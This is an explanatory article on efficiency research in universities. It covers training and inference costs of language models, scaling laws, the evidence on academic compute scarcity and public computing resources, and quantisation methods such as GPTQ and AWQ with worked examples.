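# Efficiency research in universities: compressed models, quantisation and new architectures under limited compute

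## What it costs to train and run a language model

Efficiency research in machine learning is the search for ways to build and run AI models with less arithmetic, less memory or fewer chips. University groups have done much of it, partly from necessity. Companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). The survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found that an academic typically has one to eight GPUs for an experiment. Most efficiency research now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models need both arithmetic and memory, and a technique that reduces one can leave the other unchanged.

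### How a transformer produces text

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To generate text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model usually has billions of them.

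Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer is a stack of layers; Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, has 80. Each token enters the stack as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer updates that vector twice. First, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The feed-forward networks hold two thirds of the weights in a transformer of standard shape, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

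An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's vector, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the newest token with every token so far by multiplying the newest token's query with each token's key, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, which the layer uses as weights to average the values. The output is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V are the stacked keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Each layer runs many of these computations in parallel, in units called heads.

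The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. With the cache, the work of generating n tokens grows with n instead of n² in the feed-forward networks, and with n² instead of n³ in attention, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter by Google DeepMind researchers in the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. The cache takes up more memory with every token.

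### Training and use

Training begins with pre-training, a long run over a very large body of text. At each position, the software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes an error, called the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter affected the loss, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. Post-training follows, and usually includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Running the finished model is called inference.

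The usual measure of compute is the number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For training, Kaplan and colleagues arrived at a short rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the forward calculation, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward calculation takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six per parameter per token.

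The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which vary in number with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 2 models at 4,096 tokens, a detailed count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12 to 20% higher than the rule's estimate. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, N is the number of weights used per token. Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a total of about 10 operations per parameter for one forward pass to write each token, another to evaluate it with a reference model, and the usual training step.

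For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Four GPUs that each sustain 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second would finish in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. That speed is roughly 40% of the peak of Nvidia's A100, a common GPU in university clusters. Khandelwal and colleagues found that estimates based on peak rather than sustained speed were too optimistic by a factor of six for untuned training code. Tuning made training 4.3 times faster on average.

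Larger runs leave the reach of four GPUs quickly. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the 6ND rule to several open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and *Apertus* (2025) gives a more detailed count for the 70-billion-parameter model of that name. At the speed assumed above, their figures translate into these times:

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on the same four GPUs |
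|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 3 days |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.4 × 10^22 | 3.6 years |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 110 years |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | 450 years |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 6,600 years |

The last row is near the top of the range for many leading models. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

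### Memory

Too little compute slows a run, but too little memory can prevent it from starting. The memory needed for the weights alone, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 14 GB at 16 bits, a common precision, and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same reduction in precision shrinks the weights from 140 GB, more than a single 80 GB data-centre GPU can hold, to 35 GB.

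Training needs far more. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, itemised the memory for the usual set-up, which does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits and updates the weights with an algorithm called Adam. Each parameter needs:

- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient, the number that tells the algorithm which way to shift the weight;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, because 16 bits can round small updates away;
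- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square.

The sum is 16 bytes per parameter, and *SlideDP* (2026) gives the same breakdown seven years later. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs 3 GB to store and 24 GB to train, and one with 7 billion needs 112 GB to train.

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward calculation that the backward calculation uses again. Rajbhandari and colleagues put this memory at about 60 GB for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 32 texts of roughly 1,000 tokens at a time. Discarding most activations and recomputing them later reduced this to about 8 GB but required a third more computation.

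Engineers can train a model with less than the conventional 16 bytes per parameter. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached 7 bytes with no measurable loss of quality in their tests. Groups with several GPUs can also divide the data structures used in training among them, as ZeRO does, but this requires more communication between the chips.

### Why generation is slow

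A GPU holds the weights in its main memory and must move them to its arithmetic units before each use. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026), Nvidia's H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes from that memory in the same time. Its arithmetic units stay busy only if the chip performs about 295 operations for every byte it reads.

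Training and processing a long prompt both meet that condition easily, because the GPU applies each weight to many tokens at once. Generating text for one user falls far short. Each new token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to read all the weights to produce a single token. It does two operations with each two-byte weight, or one operation per byte, which is 1/295 of what the arithmetic units could handle.

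For the 7-billion-parameter model, reading the 14 GB of weights takes about 4.2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.014 milliseconds. The H100 can therefore produce at most about 240 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. With 4-bit weights the limit rises to about 960, so a method that only makes weights smaller can also make a model faster.

Serving many users together helps, since one reading of the weights then yields a token for each of them. With short texts, around 295 simultaneous users would bring the H100's reading and arithmetic into balance. But each user's text has its own key-value cache, and the GPU must read that too at every step. The size of the cache in bytes is

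2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. In Llama-3-70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, this comes to 327,680 bytes for every token. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB.

A small model's cache can also take up more memory than its weights. *PackKV* (2025) gives 50 GB of cache for a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model at 100,000 tokens, compared with 14 GB of weights. Code Llama 7B has an older design that stores separate keys and values for every head. Llama-3-70B shares each key-value pair among eight query heads, so its cache is smaller per token even though the model is ten times larger. Singh found a twelvefold range in cache per token across six well-known models, but in all of them the cache grew in proportion to the length of the text.

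A smaller key-value cache can greatly increase the output of a shared machine. How To Scale Your Model considers Llama 2 13B on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with texts of 8,192 tokens. The chips have enough memory for about 16 texts at once, which gives a theoretical maximum of roughly 790 tokens per second across all users. If the cache were a fifth of the size, 64 texts would fit and the maximum would be about 3,760 tokens per second.

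### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly, following a power law, as parameters, data and compute increase, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A formula fitted to such a trend is called a scaling law. With one, a group can train a series of small models and forecast the loss of a larger model before paying to train it.

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters:

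L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The term with N is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from a finite amount of training. Researchers estimate the five constants from experiments.

The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data points from one of its plots and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is

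L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36 ≈ 2.53. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes 100 times the compute, the loss falls to 2.13. The part of the loss that training can reduce shrinks from 0.71 to 0.31, a drop of a little over half.

A group can also use the formula to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute, because it was trained on about four times as much text. The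 resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fit with three ways of counting parameters, which gave counts that differed by up to 15.2%, and the ratio stayed at about 20.

Developers often ignore the rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. This is an inefficient use of training compute, but it produces a better model of a size that is cheap to run.

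### Measuring a better method

Scaling laws provide a common unit for improvements. Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting them into compute. If a model is trained with compute C and a new method, and the old method would need an estimated compute C′ to perform equally well, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

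Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured this gain for the transformer over the LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the more demanding loss of 2.5. A gain can thus depend on scale, and a single figure means little without the loss or compute at which it was measured. Even a tenfold gain would still leave the 10^26 FLOP run on four GPUs taking 660 years, down from 6,600.

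### Which cost each method lowers

Quantisation lowers the number of bits per weight. Quantising a finished model saves memory and speeds up generation, but doesn't reduce the compute used for pre-training. Low-precision training similarly uses fewer bits for the arithmetic and for the values that take up 16 bytes per parameter during training.

Pruning removes weights from a trained model, and distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Both lower the parameter count N, which is a factor in the memory needed for weights, the bytes a GPU reads for each token and the 6ND estimate of training compute. Better optimisers, training recipes and selection of training text reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss without changing N.

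Linear attention lowers the memory per token of text by replacing the growing cache with a store of fixed size. Hybrid models replace only part of the cache, since they keep ordinary attention in some layers. If Llama-3-70B had ordinary attention in only 20 of its 80 layers, its cache for 128,000 tokens would take about 10 GB instead of 42 GB.

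## How scarce compute has shaped university research

Universities now release very few of the AI models that researchers regard as important. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, other organisations made two, and academia alone made one. The data come from the research group Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for a state-of-the-art result, historical significance or a high citation rate, so the list is not exhaustive. It also leaves out methods, so a university group that finds a better way to compress someone else's model adds nothing to the academic total.

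Academic labs produced about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined 650 notable models and counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter for compute among models of its time. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

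A common explanation for efficiency research is that this decline left academics unable to train large models, so they learned to do more with small ones. There is good evidence that academics are short of compute, but it is harder to show that the shortage is why they took up efficiency research.

### GPUs per researcher

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students, what hardware they had. They recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so the small sample is not random, and people unhappy with their hardware may have been keener to answer.

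The typical survey respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to Nvidia's H100, then its newest data-centre GPU. Renting was rarely an alternative, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

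Access could be poor even where a university owned enough chips. Some respondents waited two or three days to use a shared cluster, and longer before conference deadlines. Another 41% had no way to run one job across several machines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, gaming cards with 24 GB of memory each. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters fills one of these cards before it stores any activations.

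Published papers suggest similar numbers. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They found 5,889 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other researchers adapt, and used a language model to extract the hardware details. The median was four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46.

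Only 16.5% of the papers gave the number of GPUs used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the text with what the first author told them. The author had used more GPUs than the paper indicated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Authors explained that they had left some experiments out of the final paper, or had run experiments on several clusters and reported only one.

The shortage also affects people outside universities. For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 NLP researchers from academia and industry in July 2021. Of the 229 who reported how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people had 86% of the sample's GPUs. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between industry and academia as a whole, because the largest holdings belonged to a few outliers and small companies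 had little. Over half of all respondents had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. However, only about 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best academic groups.

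Access to compute also differs between universities. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the widening gap between large companies and less prestigious universities to unequal access to compute.

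### What academic hardware can train

Many academics assume that they can't pre-train models. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this by estimating how long it would take to train published models of up to 7 billion parameters on academic GPUs, using the original training recipes. Full runs would have taken years, so they timed a few training steps for each configuration and extrapolated to the full number. They tried nearly 3,000 configurations in about 2,000 GPU-hours.

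Some optimisations have no drawback for the user, such as compiling the model into faster GPU code or replacing standard operations with hand-tuned ones. Others save memory but slow training. A group can recompute activations and divide the weights, gradients and Adam's averages among its GPUs. It can also move the weights and averages to the computer's ordinary memory. The GPU can then process more text at once, which sometimes saves more time than these methods lose. In tests, the best combination of memory-saving methods was on average 4.7 times faster than the worst, and the median combination was slower than using none.

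The developers of Pythia-1B, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, had trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s would need 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best ones. That is 72 GPU-days, a saving of more than 60% over the original run, though newer hardware accounts for part of it. Their estimates for the Pythia family, in days, show how quickly training time rises with size:

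| Model | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | 77 | 18 | 9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 485 | 71 | 35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,769 | 170 | 77 |

University labs can shorten training to some extent by spending more on hardware. A $4,000 machine with two RTX 3090s would take 108 days to train Pythia-1B, while a machine with four H100s, costing about $130,000, would take 8 days.

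These estimates are for a single run in which nothing goes wrong, but research usually needs several runs. A group comparing five training recipes on Pythia-1B would occupy its four A100s for 90 days, and still could not be sure that the best recipe would also be best for a larger model. Khandelwal and colleagues observe that many groups therefore avoid controlled pre-training experiments altogether.

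### What academics work on instead

In the same survey, 70 to 80% of respondents used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones. Only 17% reported pre-training experiments on models below 1 billion parameters.

The papers that Hao and colleagues classified show the same preference. Of these, 13.3% were about pre-training, 36.1% about post-training and 48.7% about inference. Pre-training was the only one of these stages that used significantly more GPUs than the others. The figures include papers from companies, but academics led about three quarters of the papers in the study. Hao and colleagues also counted work on the robustness and safety of deployed models as inference, so the 48.7% doesn't measure efficiency research alone.

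Besiroglu and colleagues looked for a link between compute and the makeup of research teams in about 1.2 million publications from 25 areas of machine learning. As a rough measure of compute, they counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in such terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers written only by academics, and a 2.76% fall in language modelling. The correlation could partly reflect companies moving into areas they found commercially promising.

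As academics moved away from training large models, they came to depend on models that companies had trained. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers on BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Some of those papers had industry authors, so the count is a better measure of BERT's popularity than of academic dependence. Hao and colleagues later found that Meta's Llama models were the most widely used in foundation model research.

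This dependence helps efficiency research because a group can start with a model that took a company millions of GPU-hours to train, compress it on one machine and compare the result with the original. But the company decides which models researchers can download and at what sizes. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 76% of respondents said it would help their work if developers released smaller versions alongside the large ones.

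More compute goes with more influence, at least as measured by citations. Hao and colleagues found that citations correlated modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with the total arithmetic speed of the hardware. Well-equipped institutions also tend to have famous researchers and good connections, which attract citations on their own. Some highly cited papers came from institutions with little compute. At ICLR, the only conference in the study that publishes its rejected papers, the rejected papers used less compute on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

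### Talent, data and compute

A Georgetown University survey provides the strongest evidence against treating compute as the main obstacle. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of about 31,000 AI researchers and engineers in the United States and received 533 complete or partial responses. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

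Gelles and colleagues asked respondents about their most significant project of the previous five years. Of the respondents, 90% said specialised knowledge or skill had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Academics reported about as many GPU-hours for their most demanding project as people in industry did.

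The main round of this survey took place in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it covered fields such as robotics and computer vision as well as language. Its measure of compute also counts all GPUs equally. An H100 can do about 14 times as many 16-bit operations in an hour as an RTX 3090, so equal GPU-hours may represent very different amounts of compute.

A more basic difficulty is that people choose projects to suit the hardware they have. One respondent would have liked more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and saw enough such projects to fill several lifetimes. Someone who works this way will rarely abandon a project for lack of compute, even though compute has determined what they work on. Gelles and colleagues suggest this self-selection as one reason why heavy users of compute worried most about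 getting enough of it. Academics who used the most compute worried more than any other group.

A university that received a thousand GPUs might still struggle to use them, because of its staffing and career incentives. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) point out that PhD students need several first-author papers within a few years. A large training run may occupy a team for months or years and produce one paper, with one first author. It also needs software engineers, whose work universities don't reward as research. Besiroglu and colleagues add that large clusters break down often enough to need dedicated staff, whom academic groups seldom have.

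### Did scarcity lead to efficiency research?

Some academics say openly that scarce compute shapes their research. One strategy in *Choose Your Weapon*, a guide for university researchers who can't match corporate budgets, is to "compromise on model scale to save on compute". Some training papers make limited hardware part of the research question, as their titles show. Examples include Izsak, Berchansky and Levy's *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget* (2021) and Geiping and Goldstein's *Cramming: Training a Language Model on a Single GPU in One Day* (2023).

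Scarce compute gave academics a reason to leave large-scale training, but efficiency research was only one of many alternatives. Togelius and Yannakakis list about a dozen strategies, most of which have nothing to do with efficiency. An academic can test ideas on toy problems, analyse models that companies have released, look for ways to break them, apply AI in a neglected field, try methods that theory suggests should fail, or found a company. They mostly work on AI for video games themselves, a field where few large companies make a serious effort.

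Even a well-funded group might have reasons to study small models. Togelius and Yannakakis mention that these models can run on devices such as vehicles, keep personal data on the device, use less energy and are easier to analyse.

Companies with abundant compute do efficiency research too. Microsoft developed ZeRO, which divides the data structures used in training among GPUs, and DeepMind produced the Chinchilla study of how to spend a training budget. A company that serves a model to millions of people pays for every token, so a small saving per token can be worth more to it than to a laboratory with four GPUs. This difference is faintly visible in a survey by Lee and colleagues, who asked which stage of a model's life had the most pressing environmental impact. People in industry were much more likely than academics to choose inference, and less likely to choose model selection, the repeated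 training runs researchers use to settle on a final design.

To test whether scarce compute led universities to do more efficiency research, a study would need to compare how much similar groups do with different amounts of compute, or before and after they gain access to a large machine. Existing studies don't make this comparison. Hao and colleagues, for example, put papers on model efficiency in a catch-all category with several other topics. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that scarcity kept most academics out of large-scale pre-training and favoured methods they could test on a few GPUs, such as compressing a finished model. Scarcity probably also increased the amount of efficiency research in universities, but companies would have had reason to do such work anyway.

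### Public computing by late 2026

Governments have tried to ease the shortage with shared machines. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives selected projects time on public supercomputers and on hardware from companies.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Gelles and colleagues work, estimated that the pilot's machines in April 2024 were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory supplied 87.5% of that capacity, but its operators planned to shut it down that October. The remaining machines were equivalent to about 600 H100s, and researchers in other sciences also used them.

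CSET also added up the computing time that the pilot had allocated to AI projects. At full speed, the total was equivalent to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training Apertus 70B, which Swiss researchers did on a public supercomputer, took about twice as much.

Companies have since contributed more. The cloud provider Voltage Park promised one million H100-hours, according to NSF. That equals 114 GPUs running for a year. TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given researchers at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month. Four machines with eight GPUs each provide 32 GPUs, a great improvement on four. If each GPU sustained 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a month would yield about 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what Llama-3.2-1B required.

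NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR in September 2026, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The NAIRR pilot had supported over 800 projects by then. The centre coordinates machines that other organisations own. It can't spend its funding of up to $35 million over five years on new hardware, according to the grant summary in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

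Other programmes do add capacity. In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with eight H100s at $250,000 in 2024. At that price, $100 million would buy about 3,200 GPUs, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff. In October, Georgia Tech opened Nexus, a supercomputer built with NSF support, to researchers across the country (Georgia Tech, 2026).

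Some universities have bought their own large machines. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Texas A&M is spending $45 million on a system with 760 GPUs. In Europe, the Swiss AI Initiative offers universities a much larger shared resource, which has 10,000 GPUs according to Khandelwal and colleagues. New York State's Empire AI consortium and the European Union's EuroHPC programme also pool machines for researchers.

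The scale of these resources varies enormously:

| Resource | GPUs | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical academic experiment, 2024 | 1–8 | One project | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Nvidia's contribution to NAIRR | At least 32 for a month | One project | TechNews |
| Texas A&M's new system | 760 | One university | Shu and colleagues |
| NAIRR pilot, April 2024 | About 5,000 H100-equivalents | Projects across the US | CSET |
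| Swiss AI Initiative | 10,000 | Swiss universities | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Meta's target for the end of 2024 | 350,000 H100s | One company | CSET |

Public machines matter to individual projects, but industry's computing capacity is growing faster than that of universities. Shu and colleagues estimate that capacity grows by about 18% a year at American universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, the ratio of industrial to university capacity doubles about every 20 months. Their figures cover all scientific computing, and AI hardware has grown faster still. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 10,000 GPUs available to Swiss universities, among the most generous provisions anywhere, come to about 0.06% of that capacity.

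## Compressing finished models by quantisation

Post-training quantisation stores the weights of a finished model with fewer bits, without retraining it. It suits small research groups because it takes minutes or hours on one GPU. University researchers, often with partners in industry, developed several of the standard methods. At 4 bits per weight, most models lose little accuracy. At 3 bits the losses become noticeable, and at 2 bits they often ruin a model, especially one that reasons at length before answering.

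### Rounding and outliers

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With b bits per weight, the rule is

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

q = round(w/s)

where max|w| is the largest absolute value among the weights. The computer stores a whole number q for each weight, and the scale s once for the whole set. To use a weight, it multiplies q by s, which restores the original to within half of s. Jørgensen (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Language Models*, notes that this symmetric rule suits weights because they tend to centre on zero. For lopsided sets of numbers, a variant of the rule adds an offset called the zero point.

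With 4 bits, q can be any whole number from −7 to 7. For the weights 0.9, −0.3, 0.12 and 0.05, the scale is 0.9/7 ≈ 0.129. If the set also contains an outlier of 9.0, the scale grows tenfold, to 1.29:

| Original weight | q | Restored weight | q with the outlier | Restored weight with the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.29 |
| −0.3 | −2 | −0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
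| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.0 | – | – | 7 | 9.00 |

With the outlier included, all three small weights round to zero instead of only the smallest, and 0.9 is restored as a value 43% too large.

At 8 bits the same outlier does little harm, because the scale is only 9/127 ≈ 0.07 and none of the five weights rounds to zero. With fewer bits, small weights round to zero even without an outlier. Of the original four weights, only 0.9 and −0.3 would stay nonzero at 3 bits, and only 0.9 at 2 bits.

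Transformers depend on outliers for their predictions, so the outliers can't simply be cut off. A common solution is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its group. The extra scales take up some memory. In an example by Jørgensen, each group of 128 weights has a 16-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point, which adds 24/128 ≈ 0.19 bits per weight. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would then take about 3.7 GB instead of 3.5 GB.

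### Keeping outliers at higher precision

Outliers also occur in activations, the vectors that each layer multiplies by a matrix of weights. To do this multiplication in fast 8-bit arithmetic, the software has to quantise the vectors as well as the weights.

In *LLM.int8()* (2022), Tim Dettmers of the University of Washington and his colleagues found that the outliers sat in the same few positions of the vectors. A product of a vector and a matrix is a sum over positions, so they could split the calculation. The software multiplies the outlier positions by their weights in 16 bits, does the rest, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8 bits, and adds the two results.

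Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues reported in *GPTQ* (2022) that LLM.int8() let Meta's 175-billion-parameter model OPT-175B run on three 80 GB GPUs instead of five, but no faster than at 16 bits. LLM.int8() also used plain rounding for the weights, which works well at 8 bits but breaks down at 3 or 4.

### Correcting errors during rounding

Frantar and Ashkboos, of IST Austria and ETH Zurich, set out to preserve the output of each layer instead of its individual weights. Their method, GPTQ, looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise

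‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the layer's original weight matrix and X holds the inputs that the layer receives when the model reads sample texts. They used 128 excerpts of 2,048 tokens from random web pages.

An error in one weight can partly cancel an error in another. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and two weights of 0.34 always receive the same input. Plain rounding turns both into 0.3, so together they contribute 0.60 times the input instead of 0.68. GPTQ would round the first to 0.3 and add the missing 0.04 to the second, making it 0.38, which rounds to 0.4. The total is then 0.70, which is much closer to 0.68.

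In a real layer, inputs are only partly alike, and the size of each correction depends on how they vary together. The matrix H = 2XXᵀ records this. The algorithm works through each layer as follows:

1. Run the sample texts through the model, collect the layer's inputs and compute H. Add a small constant to its diagonal for numerical stability and invert it.
2. Round the first column of W, which holds the weights that multiply the first input.
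3. For each rounded weight, divide the rounding error by the corresponding diagonal entry of H⁻¹. Multiply the result by the matching column of H⁻¹ to get the corrections, and subtract these from the weights in the same row that are still unrounded.
4. Repeat with the next column until the whole matrix is done. For speed, work in blocks of 128 columns and correct the columns beyond the block only when the block is finished.
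5. After each transformer block, pass the sample texts through the quantised version to produce the inputs for the next. Later layers are thereby fitted to the slightly wrong inputs that they will receive in use.

The correction formula came from an earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, which at each step rounded the weight that would add the least error. Each row of the matrix therefore had its own rounding order and needed separate updates to H⁻¹. This took about an hour for an image classifier with 25 million parameters and was far too slow for a model thousands of times larger.

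Frantar and colleagues found that in large layers a fixed order works almost as well. All rows can then share the same updates, which reduces the work by a factor of about 4,000 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Repeated updates still built up numerical errors, which ruined at least a few layers in most models above a few billion parameters. GPTQ avoids this by using Cholesky decomposition, a stable standard procedure, to compute everything it needs from H⁻¹ in advance.

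On a single A100, GPTQ quantised OPT-175B in 4.2 hours and BLOOM-176B, another open-weight model, in 3.8 hours. Frantar and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. For OPT-175B on Wikipedia text, they found:

| Bits per weight | Plain rounding | GPTQ |
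|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 8.34 | 8.34 |
| 4 | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 | 7,300 | 8.68 |
| About 2.2, with a scale for every 128 weights | – | 9.58 |

Plain rounding to 4 bits gave the 175-billion-parameter model a higher (worse) perplexity than the unquantised 13-billion-parameter version, which had a perplexity of 10.13. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the larger model took 63 GB and fitted on one 80 GB GPU, with room for its key-value cache.

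Quantisation generally degraded smaller models more. At 3 bits, the perplexity of OPT-6.7B rose from 10.86 to 14.86. OPT-66B was an exception. Its perplexity rose from 9.34 to 14.16, possibly because many units in its early layers were inactive.

### Rescaling the weights that matter most

Ji Lin and colleagues at MIT took a simpler approach in *AWQ* (2023). A small error in a weight matters more if the weight usually multiplies a large input, so AWQ runs sample texts through the model and measures these inputs, called activations, to find the weights that most need protecting. Protecting 1% of the weights can greatly reduce the damage from quantisation, according to *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025), a study that used AWQ on AI models for programming.

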